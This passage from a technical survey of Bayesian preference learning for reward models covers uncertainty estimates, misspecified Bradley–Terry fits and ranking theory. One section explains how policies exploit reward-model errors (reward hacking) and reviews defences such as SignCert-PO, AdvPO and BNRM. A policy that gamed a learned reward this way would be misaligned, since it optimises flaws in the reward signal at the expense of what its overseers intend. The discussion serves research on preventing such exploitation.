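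With $b=2\nu/d+1$, the regret after $K$ comparisons grows no faster than

$$K^{\,1-\frac{(b-1)^2}{2b(b+1)}},$$

up to logarithms. This is always slower than $K$, so the average loss approaches zero for every Matérn kernel. The rate is slow, however. With five inputs and $\nu=2.5$, the exponent is $11/12$, so halving the bound on the average loss takes 4,096 times as many comparisons. For single choices, the bound of Kayal and colleagues needs only 16 times as many.

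The bound is also proportional to $\kappa$, which is about 485 million for 20 steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Kayal and colleagues remove this factor by comparing only options that are nearly tied, but an agent in a random environment can't choose exactly which trajectories it will produce. For the same reason, it can't divide the state space into small regions and learn each one separately, which is the only known way to reach the best possible rate with kernels. No one knows whether any method can reach that rate from comparisons of trajectories.

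## Uncertainty estimates for language-model reward models

A Gaussian process needs a matrix with one row and one column for every comparison, which becomes impractical with the tens of thousands of comparisons used for language-model reward models. An approach that takes less compute is to keep the network's features fixed and compute a posterior only for the final linear map that turns them into a reward. The matrix then has one row and one column for every feature, regardless of the number of comparisons.

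### A posterior for the last layer

Let $z$ be the network's last internal state for a prompt and answer, and $w$ the weights of the final map, so that the reward is $w^\top z$. With a Gaussian prior of precision $\lambda$ (the inverse of its variance), the Laplace approximation gives a Gaussian posterior centred on the MAP estimate $\hat w$. Its precision matrix is the prior precision plus the curvature that each comparison adds:

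$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^n s_i\, x_i x_i^\top, \qquad s_i = \sigma(\hat w^\top x_i)\big(1-\sigma(\hat w^\top x_i)\big).$$

For a new pair with feature difference $x$, the expected reward gap is $\hat w^\top x$ and its variance is $x^\top H^{-1} x$.

In the earlier example, the answer that cites a source won two comparisons and lost one, and politeness never differed. With standard normal priors, $H$ has 1.73 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If two new answers differ only in citing a source, the gap between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.76. If they also differ in politeness, the standard deviation rises to 1.26, because the comparisons give no information about politeness.

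For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 features, $H$ has about 17 million entries, whereas a matrix for all 8 billion parameters would have about $6\times10^{19}$. Fitting the head is also a convex problem, because the reward gap is linear in $w$, and the prior ensures that $H$ has an inverse. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, point out that the Hessian of a whole network may be indefinite, meaning that the loss curves downwards in some directions. An indefinite matrix cannot be the precision matrix of a Gaussian.

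A last-layer posterior therefore leaves out uncertainty about the features, as the posterior in Bayesian REX does. If the network maps a correct proof and a subtly wrong one to the same vector, then $x=0$, and the formula gives a gap of zero with no uncertainty. A network trained from a different starting point might have mapped the two proofs to different vectors.

### The four methods in RewardUQ

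*RewardUQ* (2026) compares a last-layer posterior with three other methods on the same models and data:

| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Layers it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation | Last layer only |
| Ensemble of small networks | Spread of 20 networks with two layers of 128 units | Only the small networks |
| Ensemble of adapters | Spread of 8 sets of small matrices added to the language model | All layers, through the added matrices |
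| Dropout with DPO | Spread over 20 random masks on the last internal state | The language model |

Each method assigns an answer a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, and the interval for the reward runs from $r-\beta u$ to $r+\beta u$.

An ensemble shows uncertainty only if its training runs end with different weights. Linear heads fitted to the same comparisons with the same penalty would show none, because they would all reach the problem's single minimum. The small networks' loss has many minima, so their runs can end at different ones. RewardUQ can also penalise each network for moving away from its random starting weights, which keeps the networks different where the data give little information.

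This penalty doesn't make the ensemble members samples from the posterior. For a linear head with squared loss and a prior precision of 1, the ensemble has the correct variance of 1 in a direction about which the comparisons give no information. In a direction where the data raise the total precision to 10, the ensemble's variance is 0.01, but the posterior's is 0.1. Randomising the data as well, as PSPL does, would supply the missing variance.

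The Bayesian head in RewardUQ also departs from the formula above by omitting the factors $s_i$, so that $H$ can be updated after each new comparison without recomputing the whole sum. Each $s_i$ is at most ¼, so this counts every comparison as at least four times as informative as it is. Where the data dominate the prior, the standard deviation is then at most half of what it should be. The printed formulas also use two different priors. The fit averages the loss over $n$ comparisons before adding the penalty, which amounts to a prior precision of $n\lambda$, but $H$ contains only $\lambda$. With 62,000 comparisons and $\lambda=0.01$, the two precisions are 620 and 0.01.

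The intervals are also too wide because RewardUQ computes one for each answer's reward, then bounds the probability of a choice by combining the top of one interval with the bottom of the other. Uncertainty about whatever the two answers share then counts twice instead of cancelling. If both answers in the example are polite and only one cites a source, their rewards have standard deviations of 1.26 and 1, which sum to 2.26, but the standard deviation of the gap is only 0.76. It is therefore safer to treat $u$ as a relative score than as a posterior standard deviation. RewardUQ sets $\beta$ to 0.5 for the linear head, and to 2 for the small networks and for dropout.

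### Scoring accuracy and confidence together

RewardUQ calls a prediction confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. Let $a$ be the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly, $c$ the share that it ranks correctly and confidently, and $e$ the share that it ranks wrongly and confidently. The ranking score is

$$\frac{c}{a+\alpha(1-a)} - \frac{e}{(1-a)+\alpha a}.$$

At $\alpha=0$, it depends only on how often correct and wrong predictions are confident. At $\alpha=1$, it is $c-e$, which favours accurate models. The researchers use $\alpha=0.2$, which gives these scores for four hypothetical models:

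| Accuracy | Correct predictions that are confident | Wrong predictions that are confident | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 50% | 10% | 0.42 |
| 80% | 90% | 50% | 0.58 |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 0.62 |

The first and last models have no uncertainty estimate, since all their predictions are confident. The last one still scores highest, so a high score may reflect accuracy alone.

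Two errors measure calibration. The expected calibration error groups predictions by their probability and averages the difference between the predicted and observed shares. The bound error does the same for the bounds, but counts only cases where the observed share falls outside them. Bounds of 0% and 100% would always pass this test. Bounds of zero width would have a bound error half the expected calibration error, so a model with no uncertainty estimate can also pass if its average predictions are good. The researchers discarded settings with a calibration error above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01 on validation data, then chose the remaining setting with the best ranking score.

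### What RewardUQ found

The tests used Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, as well as versions with up to 8 billion parameters that Skywork had already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The adapter ensemble and dropout ran only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require. The researchers trained on UltraFeedback (62,000 comparisons), a Skywork data set (77,000) and the Tulu 3 data (273,000), and tested on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning. UltraFeedback's scores come from GPT-4, so the uncertainty estimates for that data set are about GPT-4's preferences rather than people's.

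The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods with frozen features did much better on the Skywork models than on the generic ones, where the adapter ensemble and dropout outperformed them. Most earlier work started from generic models, and the researchers conclude that it would have benefited from starting with a model already trained on preferences.

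This result partly reflects accuracy, since the Skywork models also ranked more pairs correctly. It also shows how much the last-layer posterior depends on features that it treats as fixed. The 26 million comparisons shaped those features, but $H$ contains only the comparisons used to fit the new head.

Each increase in model size improved the ranking score by less, because confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct predictions rose. All four methods were similarly calibrated, with errors mostly below 0.10 for the predictions and 0.04 for the bounds. But the bound error for the ensemble of small networks rose sharply on the generic 32-billion-parameter model.

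### Choosing questions for a language model

Cercola and colleagues test whether uncertainty estimates are useful for choosing comparisons, which RewardUQ does not. Their reward model is based on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the method draws a reward function from the last-layer posterior and selects the answer that scores highest under it. It then picks a second answer based on how well that answer is likely to score and how uncertain the outcome of the comparison is. A setting between 0 and 1 balances these two criteria, and at 1 the method ignores the uncertainty of the outcome. The baseline compares two random answers.

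PairRM, another reward model, made all the choices in place of people. The table shows accuracy on unseen pairs:

| Labels | Random pairs | Chosen pairs, worst of five settings | Chosen pairs, best of five settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 56.1% | 57.7% | 59.7% |
| 3,500 | 54.9% | 58.7% | 63.5% |

The best settings gained 3.6 and 8.6 percentage points. The first row averages three runs, but the second comes from a single run. In that run, the baseline did worse with 3,500 labels than with 1,400, so part of the larger gain may be due to chance.

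The best setting with 3,500 labels was 1, so uncertainty affected the choice of questions only through the random draw that selected the first answer. The experiment has no baseline that asks about high-scoring answers without using a posterior, so some of the gain may come from asking about better answers. The posterior covers only the head's roughly 512 weights, although training changed about 6 million parameters in the last two layers.

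The head's fixed size makes the method practical when there are many comparisons. On an artificial problem with ten inputs, a Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the last-layer method completed all 4,000.

### Tracking a subspace of the weights

PreferenceEKF, the method in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, estimates uncertainty beyond the last layer. It writes the parameters of the whole network as $\theta = \theta_0 + Av$, where $v$ contains only 200 numbers. The method first trains the network on eight comparisons and saves its parameters along the way. The last saved parameters become $\theta_0$, and the main directions in which the parameters moved become the columns of $A$.

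An extended Kalman filter then maintains a Gaussian with mean $m$ and covariance $C$ over $v$. Let $\hat p$ be the predicted probability that the first option wins, $g$ the gradient of that probability with respect to $v$, and $y$ the answer, coded as 1 or 0. Each answer changes the Gaussian as follows:

$$k = \frac{Cg}{g^\top C g + V}, \qquad m \leftarrow m + k\,(y-\hat p), \qquad C \leftarrow C - k\,g^\top C .$$

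The filter treats each answer as a measurement of the probability with noise variance $V$. It uses each answer once and doesn't have to store it, while the other methods in the comparison retrain on all the data after every answer.

The estimate depends on the choice of $V$. With one weight, a standard normal prior and one win, the MAP estimate is 0.40. Setting $V=0.25$, the variance of a 50:50 answer, also gives 0.40. The researchers set $V=0.07$, the variance of an answer that people give 92% of the time, which raises the estimate to 0.94. This value suits their simulated labels, about 5–15% of which were wrong, but it changes the estimate too much after answers about near-ties. They found that performance was sensitive to the noise settings.

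They tested the filter on 12 robot-control and maze tasks, with eight initial labels and 60 further ones per task. A program generated the labels from the true reward. The table compares methods by how well they predicted unseen choices over the course of learning, using a normalised area under the learning curve:

| Comparison | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, chosen questions against random ones | 0.01 | 0.077 |
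| Ensemble, chosen questions against random ones | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Filter against ensemble, both with chosen questions | 0.05 | < 0.001 |
| Filter against last-layer sampling, both with chosen questions | 0.01 | 0.064 |

Choosing questions by information gain helped the ensemble but did not significantly help the filter. The filter with random questions was still about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen questions, so better inference from each answer mattered more than better questions. For these small networks, Markov chain Monte Carlo on the last layer alone did almost as well as the filter, but took about 780 minutes instead of 12.

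The researchers also tried crowd-sourced human labels. No method predicted these labels well, and choosing questions did not help any of them. The researchers suggest that the people disagreed, which a single Gaussian can't represent. They did not test language models, and they say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models as large as those.

### Why a policy finds the errors

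A policy that maximises a learned reward tends to find answers whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose it can choose among 100 answers. Fifty ordinary ones have a true reward of 1, and the reward model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.1. Fifty strange ones have a true reward of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the highest predicted reward is on average 2.25 among the strange answers and 1.22 among the ordinary ones, so the policy will usually choose a strange answer with a true reward of 0.

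Subtracting two standard deviations from every prediction lowers these averages to 0.25 and 1.02, so the policy will usually choose an ordinary answer. This works only if the estimated uncertainty is larger where the errors are larger. If all answers have the same estimated uncertainty, the subtraction doesn't change their order.

Shared errors are also a problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which ensembles reduced exploitation, but policies still exploited misleading features that every member rewarded. The sampled Atari rewards shared an error of this kind in Seaquest.

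### A ball or an ellipsoid

Ono and colleagues propose SignCert-PO, a defence against reward exploitation that needs neither an ensemble nor the reward model's training data. During policy training, the language model writes several answers to the same prompt. An answer's advantage $A_j$ is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so an error that changes the sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Ono and colleagues assume that such errors often cause reward exploitation.

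With a linear head, the researchers compute the smallest change to its weights that would bring the advantage to zero. Let $d_j$ be the answer's feature vector minus the group's average. This distance is then

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert d_j\rVert}.$$

They multiply each advantage by $1-\varepsilon/\Delta_j$. For a positive advantage, the result is the lowest value it can have if the weights move by at most $\varepsilon$, so the method considers the worst case over a ball of weights. A Gaussian posterior would give an ellipsoid instead, which is narrow in the directions the comparisons determine well and wide in the others. The lowest advantages are

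$$\text{ball: } A_j - \varepsilon\lVert d_j\rVert, \qquad \text{ellipsoid: } A_j - c\sqrt{d_j^\top H^{-1} d_j},$$

where $c$ is the number of standard deviations.

Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.5 and a $d_j$ of length 1. The first differs from the average in a direction where $H$ is 100, and the second in a direction where $H$ is 1. With $\varepsilon=0.4$, the ball gives both a worst-case advantage of 0.1. With $c=1$, the ellipsoid gives 0.4 for the first and −0.5 for the second. The ball's shape doesn't depend on how many comparisons support each direction. It is the same as the posterior's shape before any comparisons are collected, when $H=\lambda I$.

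This limitation comes from working without the training data, which companies often don't publish with their reward models. AdvPO, an earlier method, uses the training data to build a confidence region around the last-layer weights, and trains the policy on a pessimistic reward from that region.

The factor $1-\varepsilon/\Delta_j$ becomes negative when $\Delta_j$ is below $\varepsilon$, and the researchers don't cut it off at zero. They choose $\varepsilon$ so that $\Delta_j$ falls below it for a set share of the answers in each batch. Even with a perfect reward model, training makes those answers less likely although their rewards are above average.

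In experiments on summarising posts and following instructions with Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, SignCert-PO had a higher win rate than the baselines, which included an ensemble and AdvPO, in most settings. A separate "gold" reward model scored the answers in place of people. SignCert-PO's ball therefore did at least as well as AdvPO's data-based region in most of these tests, although the two methods differ in more than the shape of the region.

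### Sparse, non-negative rewards

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change the reward model itself. Their method, BNRM, computes 1,024 factors $\theta_k$ for each answer and multiplies them by shared weights $\Phi_k$:

$$r = \sum_k \theta_k \Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0,\ \Phi_k \ge 0 .$$

Both have a Gamma prior whose density is proportional to $e^{-t}$ for $t\ge0$. On the shared weights, this prior acts like the L1 penalty described earlier, so if the factors were fixed, finding the MAP weights would be a convex problem with a sparse solution. But BNRM trains the weights jointly with the language model that produces the factors, so the full problem is not convex.

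The method approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, using a Weibull for each factor and weight. A penalty keeps these distributions close to the prior, and its strength in the main experiments is 0.00001. Because the loss is an average over pairs, Bayes' rule with 40,000 comparisons would set the penalty's strength at 0.000025 for the shared weights, which is fairly close to the strength used. For an answer's own factors it would be 1, far above the strength used, so the spread of those factors is not a reliable measure of uncertainty.

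With 40,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, which Duan and colleagues describe as human annotations, BNRM improved the accuracy of a Gemma-2B reward model on unseen pairs from 68.8% to 74.2%. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 64.5% to 72.5%, while an ordinary ensemble reached 65.2%. With 400,000 comparisons, the RewardBench gain was 5 points instead of 8.

BNRM also relied less on length than the ordinary model did. On difficult pairs in which the worse answer is longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12. But accuracy on these pairs rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, so BNRM still gave the worse answer a higher reward in most of them.

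The most direct test of exploitation was to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest reward. As the selection became stronger, the ordinary reward model increasingly chose answers that a gold reward model did not rate highly, while BNRM's choices continued to agree with the gold model. BNRM's reward formula does not subtract anything for uncertainty, so this benefit may come from sparsity and the non-negative weights.

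Duan and colleagues then trained language models on the BNRM reward and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report that the average score rose by 12.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 6.6 for a second model, but the printed averages for the original models don't match those models' individual benchmark scores. Recomputing the averages gives gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points. Two benchmarks, on trivia and reading comprehension, account for 7.0 of the 7.5 points.

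In a small human evaluation, two experts compared 50 pairs of answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after this training, without knowing which was which. One preferred the trained model in 26 pairs and the original in 21, and the other preferred the trained model in 25 and the original in 10. Neither expert compared the trained model with one trained on an ordinary reward, so their judgements don't show whether BNRM reduced exploitation.

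## When human choices do not follow the assumed model

The uncertainty estimates in the previous section all use the Bradley–Terry likelihood. If no reward reproduces people's true choice probabilities, that likelihood is misspecified. With a linear reward, the loss is still convex and an algorithm can find its minimum, but the reward at that minimum must be interpreted differently.

### When a Bradley–Terry reward exists

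In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee and colleagues start from the recorded data instead of an assumed reward. For a given prompt, let $P(y,y')$ be the share of the data in which people choose $y$ and reject $y'$. A Bradley–Terry reward exists exactly when some positive function $h$ satisfies

$$\frac{P(y,y')}{P(y',y)} = \frac{h(y)}{h(y')}$$

for every compared pair, and the reward is then $\log h$. The left-hand side is the odds of choosing $y$ over $y'$. If $f(y,y')$ is the logarithm of these odds, the condition means that the log-odds cancel around any three answers:

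$$f(A,B)+f(B,C)+f(C,A)=0 .$$

For example, suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. Each of these has odds of 1.5, so under the Bradley–Terry model the odds of A over C must be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is a probability of 69%. If people actually choose A over C 90% of the time, no Bradley–Terry reward can match all three rates, even though the ranking A, B, C is consistent. Random answers also break this multiplication rule. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a reward gap of 2 gives a win rate of 84%. Multiplying the odds for two such gaps would give a win rate of 97%, but the actual rate for a gap of 4 is 93%.

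If the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently from two distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$, the condition always holds and the reward is $\log(p_+/p_-)$. Pukdee and colleagues note that designers can do this with one generator for good answers and another for bad ones. But the reward measures how much more often the good generator produces an answer than the bad one, so it also includes any difference in style between them. Producing the chosen answer by editing the rejected one breaks the independence.

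However, dependence between the winner and the loser doesn't by itself rule out a Bradley–Terry reward. If people compare A only with B and C only with D, we can identify the loser from the winner even when every choice follows the model.

### The closest model for the pairs people compared

When no such reward exists, the fit finds the closest one. Let $p$ be the true probability that people choose $y$ over $y'$, let $q_r=\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$ be the model's prediction, and let $\rho$ be the pair's share of all comparisons. With unlimited data, Pukdee and colleagues show that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss is the same as minimising

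$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \rho\,\Big[p\ln\frac{p}{q_r}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q_r}\Big].$$

The term in brackets is the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities. A pair that people compare ten times as often counts ten times as much, so the target of the fit depends on how often they compare each pair as well as on their preferences.

In the example with win rates of 60%, 60% and 90%, the fitted model predicts 68%, 68% and 82% if each pair is compared equally often. The ranking is right, but each prediction is off by 8 percentage points.

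Pukdee and colleagues tested this result on 16 artificial items with a neural reward. They distorted the choice probabilities by adding cycles, each of which raises an answer's chances against one rival and lowers them against another. The table gives averages over five runs:

| Comparisons | Reward error, model holds | Reward error, model fails | Choice probability error, model holds | Choice probability error, model fails |
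|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

Both fits approached the same target reward, but when the model failed, more data could not remove the error in the choice probabilities. The researchers built the cycles so that every answer's expected number of wins, and therefore the target, stayed the same. The experiment confirms the theorem, but it doesn't show that other violations of the model leave the learned reward unaffected.

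### Margin and connectivity

With a finite number of comparisons, the fit also misses its target. A pair still ends up in the right order if the error in its reward gap is smaller than the true gap, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin. The size of the error depends on connectivity, which extends the idea of coverage for linear rewards to any class of reward functions:

$$\lambda = \min_{f,g}\ \frac{\text{average of } (\Delta f-\Delta g)^2 \text{ over the training pairs}}{\text{average of } (\Delta f-\Delta g)^2 \text{ over the test pairs}} .$$

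Here $f$ and $g$ are any two different rewards in the class, and $\Delta f$ is the difference between the rewards $f$ gives the two answers in a pair. The connectivity $\lambda$ is low if two rewards can nearly agree on the training pairs but disagree strongly on the test pairs. Suppose there are three answers, A, B and C, and the test pairs are spread evenly over them. If the training pairs are also spread evenly, $\lambda=1$. If 98% of the training comparisons are between A and B, 1% are between A and C, and 1% are between B and C, $\lambda$ falls to 0.03, because an error in C's reward barely affects the training loss.

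The share of test pairs that the fit ranks correctly is, with high probability, at least

$$\Pr(\text{margin}\ge k)-\frac{D\,E_n}{k^2\lambda}$$

for any $k>0$, where $D$ is a constant and $E_n$ depends on the complexity of the reward class and typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The bound assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. A more general version allows the true reward to lie outside the class, but it still doesn't cover cyclic preferences.

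In simulations, spacing the rewards evenly without changing their order improved accuracy, especially with few comparisons. When the rejected answers were nearly all terrible or nearly all excellent, connectivity was low and accuracy was poor. Choosing the rejected answers to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

Pukdee and colleagues also fitted linear rewards to frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four data sets. They tested all four rewards on UltraFeedback pairs that another reward model had relabelled:

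| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

Neither quantity alone explains the accuracies. SHP had the highest connectivity and the smallest margin, while HH-RLHF had a large margin but the lowest accuracy. Four data sets are too few to test a theory with two explanatory variables. The connectivity estimates also look unreliable. Training and testing on the same distribution should give a connectivity of 1, but the estimate for UltraFeedback was 0.0009. Much of this difference may arise because the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix with 4,096 rows is hard to estimate from 10,000 pairs.

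### A cycle of three answers

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. The log-odds are $\ln 2$ for each pair, so they sum to 2.08 instead of zero.

If people compare each pair equally often, every answer wins half of its comparisons. Equal rewards predict exactly this, so they fit best. The model then predicts 50% for each pair, although one answer in each pair actually wins 67% of the time.

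When people compare some pairs more often than others, the fit produces a ranking that is not in their preferences. If they compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, the fitted rewards are 0.29 for A, 0 for C and −0.29 for B. If people with the same preferences compare B with C ten times as often instead, B comes first, A second and C last.

A cycle like this can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

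### A posterior that becomes certain of the wrong probabilities

The posterior doesn't reveal the problem, and it becomes more confident with more data. With standard normal priors on the three rewards and equal counts, the Laplace approximation gives the reward gap between A and B a variance of $2/(1+0.75m)$ after $m$ comparisons of each pair. If the recorded shares are exactly two thirds, the central 95% posterior interval for A's chance of beating B is 36% to 64% for $m=30$, and 48.5% to 51.5% for $m=3{,}000$. Both intervals exclude the true value of 67%.

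This is an example of a general result. Kleijn and van der Vaart showed in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) that, under conditions on the prior and the size of the model, the posterior of a misspecified model concentrates near the parameters with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. It therefore approaches the same target as the maximum likelihood estimate.

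Its width can also be wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that for smooth models with finitely many parameters, the posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the maximum likelihood estimate. Let $V$ be the average curvature of the loss per observation at the target, and $J$ the average outer product of its gradient with itself. The two relevant covariance matrices are

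$$\text{posterior: } \frac1n V^{-1}, \qquad \text{estimate over repeated data sets: } \frac1n V^{-1}JV^{-1}.$$

If the model is right, $J=V$ and the two are equal. Otherwise, a 95% posterior range can contain the target in far more or far fewer than 95% of data sets. In the paper's example, the model is a normal distribution with variance 1. If the true variance is 4, the 95% range for the mean contains the true mean in 67% of data sets. If the true variance is 0.25, the figure is 99.99%.

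In the three-answer cycle with fixed counts, the posterior's width is nearly right, at about 6% wider than the variation between data sets. But the posterior describes uncertainty about the closest reward, which predicts the wrong probabilities. Using the second covariance matrix would correct the width, but the posterior would still describe uncertainty about the same reward.

Dependence between answers, as in the split rankings discussed earlier, has a much larger effect on the posterior's width. If 100 people each judge the same pair ten times and always repeat their first answer, a posterior computed as if the 1,000 answers were independent is about 3.2 times too narrow. Its 95% range contains the target in only about 46% of data sets.

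Hierarchical models, in which each person can have their own parameters, are one way to represent such dependence. But if such a model is itself wrong, posterior ranges can again be too narrow or too wide, according to *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023).

### Hidden context and Borda counts

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what the fitted reward means when people disagree. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, which instructions they followed and any momentary errors of judgement.

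Their main theorem says that if people compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit with a squared penalty ranks answers by their Borda count. This is the average probability that an answer beats another one, a quantity that some voting systems use to pick a winner. The proof needs only the slope of the loss. At the minimum, every answer $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_b p(a,b) = \sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) + c\,r(a),$$

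where $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$, and $c>0$ comes from the penalty. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every answer, so a higher Borda count means a higher reward.

Borda counts do not measure how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps mostly high-income students apply to university. Low-income students benefit greatly from information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme, while the others would rather see something else. Suppose 20% of users are low-income and gain 10 units from the information, and the other 80% lose 1 unit. The average gain is 1.2 units, but 80% of users choose the answer without the information, so the fit gives that answer 1.39 more reward.

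The fit can also contradict the majority. Suppose 55% of people rank three answers A > B > C, 40% rank them B > C > A, and 5% rank them C > B > A. Then 55% prefer A to each of the others, and 95% prefer B to C. B has the highest Borda count, and without a penalty the fit gives it 0.44 more reward than A. If C weren't among the options, A would come first. The 55% who like A best could also put it first by claiming to prefer C to B, so annotators can have a reason to lie.

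Disagreement does not always harm the ranking. If hidden context adds independent noise from the same well-behaved distribution to every answer's value, as in Thurstone's simplest case, the fitted reward ranks answers by their average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, fits a distribution of values for each answer instead of a single number. One version uses a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and predicts that A beats B with probability

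$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version gives probabilities to a fixed list of possible values. The spread represents disagreement or missing information, so unlike the spread of a posterior, it need not shrink as comparisons accumulate.

They tested both versions on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The measure $r^2$ is the share of the variation in value that the answers themselves explain. For the normal version, it was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the combined data, so the method detected the conflict without labels showing which instructions applied to each pair.

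The researchers then measured how often each reward scored a harmful answer above a safe one, on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. An ordinary reward trained on the combined data did so 25% of the time. For the version with a fixed list, scoring answers by the lowest 1% of the fitted distribution of values reduced this to 13%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to 66%. The benefit came from the cautious scoring, because without it the same model scored the harmful answer higher 32% of the time.

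### Whether a low loss means a good ranking

Training minimises a convex loss instead of the number of wrongly ranked pairs, which is hard to minimise directly because it changes in jumps. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that minimising the logistic loss also maximises accuracy if the predictor can give every pair any log-odds. For such a predictor, if the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, the accuracy is within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of the best possible.

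A reward function is more restricted because, for any three answers A, B and C, its predicted log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero. The same applies to DPO, whose reward is the change in an answer's log-probability. Wills and colleagues measure how far the true preferences violate this constraint by drawing three answers at random, summing the true log-odds in the same way and averaging the square of the sum. The result, called the triangle-curl $\mathcal I$, is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. For a sufficiently rich class of rewards, the lowest achievable loss exceeds that of an unrestricted predictor by at most $\mathcal I/24$. If all true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the excess is also at least $\delta^2\mathcal I/6$, and a larger network can't remove this excess.

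In the three-answer cycle, independent draws give three different answers with probability $2/9$, so $\mathcal I=\tfrac29(3\ln2)^2\approx0.96$. With $\delta$ close to one third, the excess loss is between 0.018 and 0.040 according to the bounds, and its exact value is 0.038.

The logistic fit can miss the best ranking even when some reward produces it. In the example with groups of 55%, 40% and 5%, the ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair and with 68% of individual choices. The logistic fit ranks B first and agrees with only 65%. The loss is convex and the optimisation finds its minimum, but when the predictor is restricted and the choice model is wrong, the reward with the lowest loss can make more mistakes than another reward.

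In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) raise a separate problem, which occurs even when every preference is clear. Suppose two answers are so similar that no reward in the class can separate them by more than 0.01. Even if everyone prefers the first answer, the best achievable logistic loss is 0.688. Giving both answers the same reward doesn't rank them correctly, but it raises the loss by only 0.005, to 0.693. Since the answers can be arbitrarily similar, no bound on the excess loss can guarantee a correct ranking for every data distribution.

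This doesn't contradict Wills and colleagues, who measure the excess against an unrestricted predictor. Such a predictor could bring the loss on this pair arbitrarily close to zero, so the excess is 0.693 instead of 0.005. Mohri and Zhong also write that minimising the loss "to zero" can leave a high ranking error, but for the logistic loss this is true only of the excess loss. Every wrongly ranked pair has a loss of at least 0.693, so an average loss near zero means that few pairs are ranked wrongly. Their theorem concerns rewards whose loss is only close to the minimum, whereas the reward that exactly minimises the loss in the example ranks the pair correctly.

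SA-DPO uses a loss that requires the chosen answer to win by a margin, and this loss has proven guarantees. The margin is smaller for answers with similar meanings, because a fixed margin would force the model to exaggerate the differences between them. In head-to-head comparisons of generated text, SA-DPO won 58.5% of the time. Like the offset in COALA, the margin means that the loss doesn't directly give a posterior.

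### Changing which pairs enter the data

Since the target depends on the pairs, changing how they are sampled can bring the data closer to the model. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee and colleagues study a labeller who always picks the truly best of $N$ answers. If the rejected answer is a separate random draw, the chosen and rejected answers are independent, so a Bradley–Terry reward exists. When no single answer has much probability, it is approximately

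$$r(y) = (N-1)\ln F(y) + \text{constant},$$

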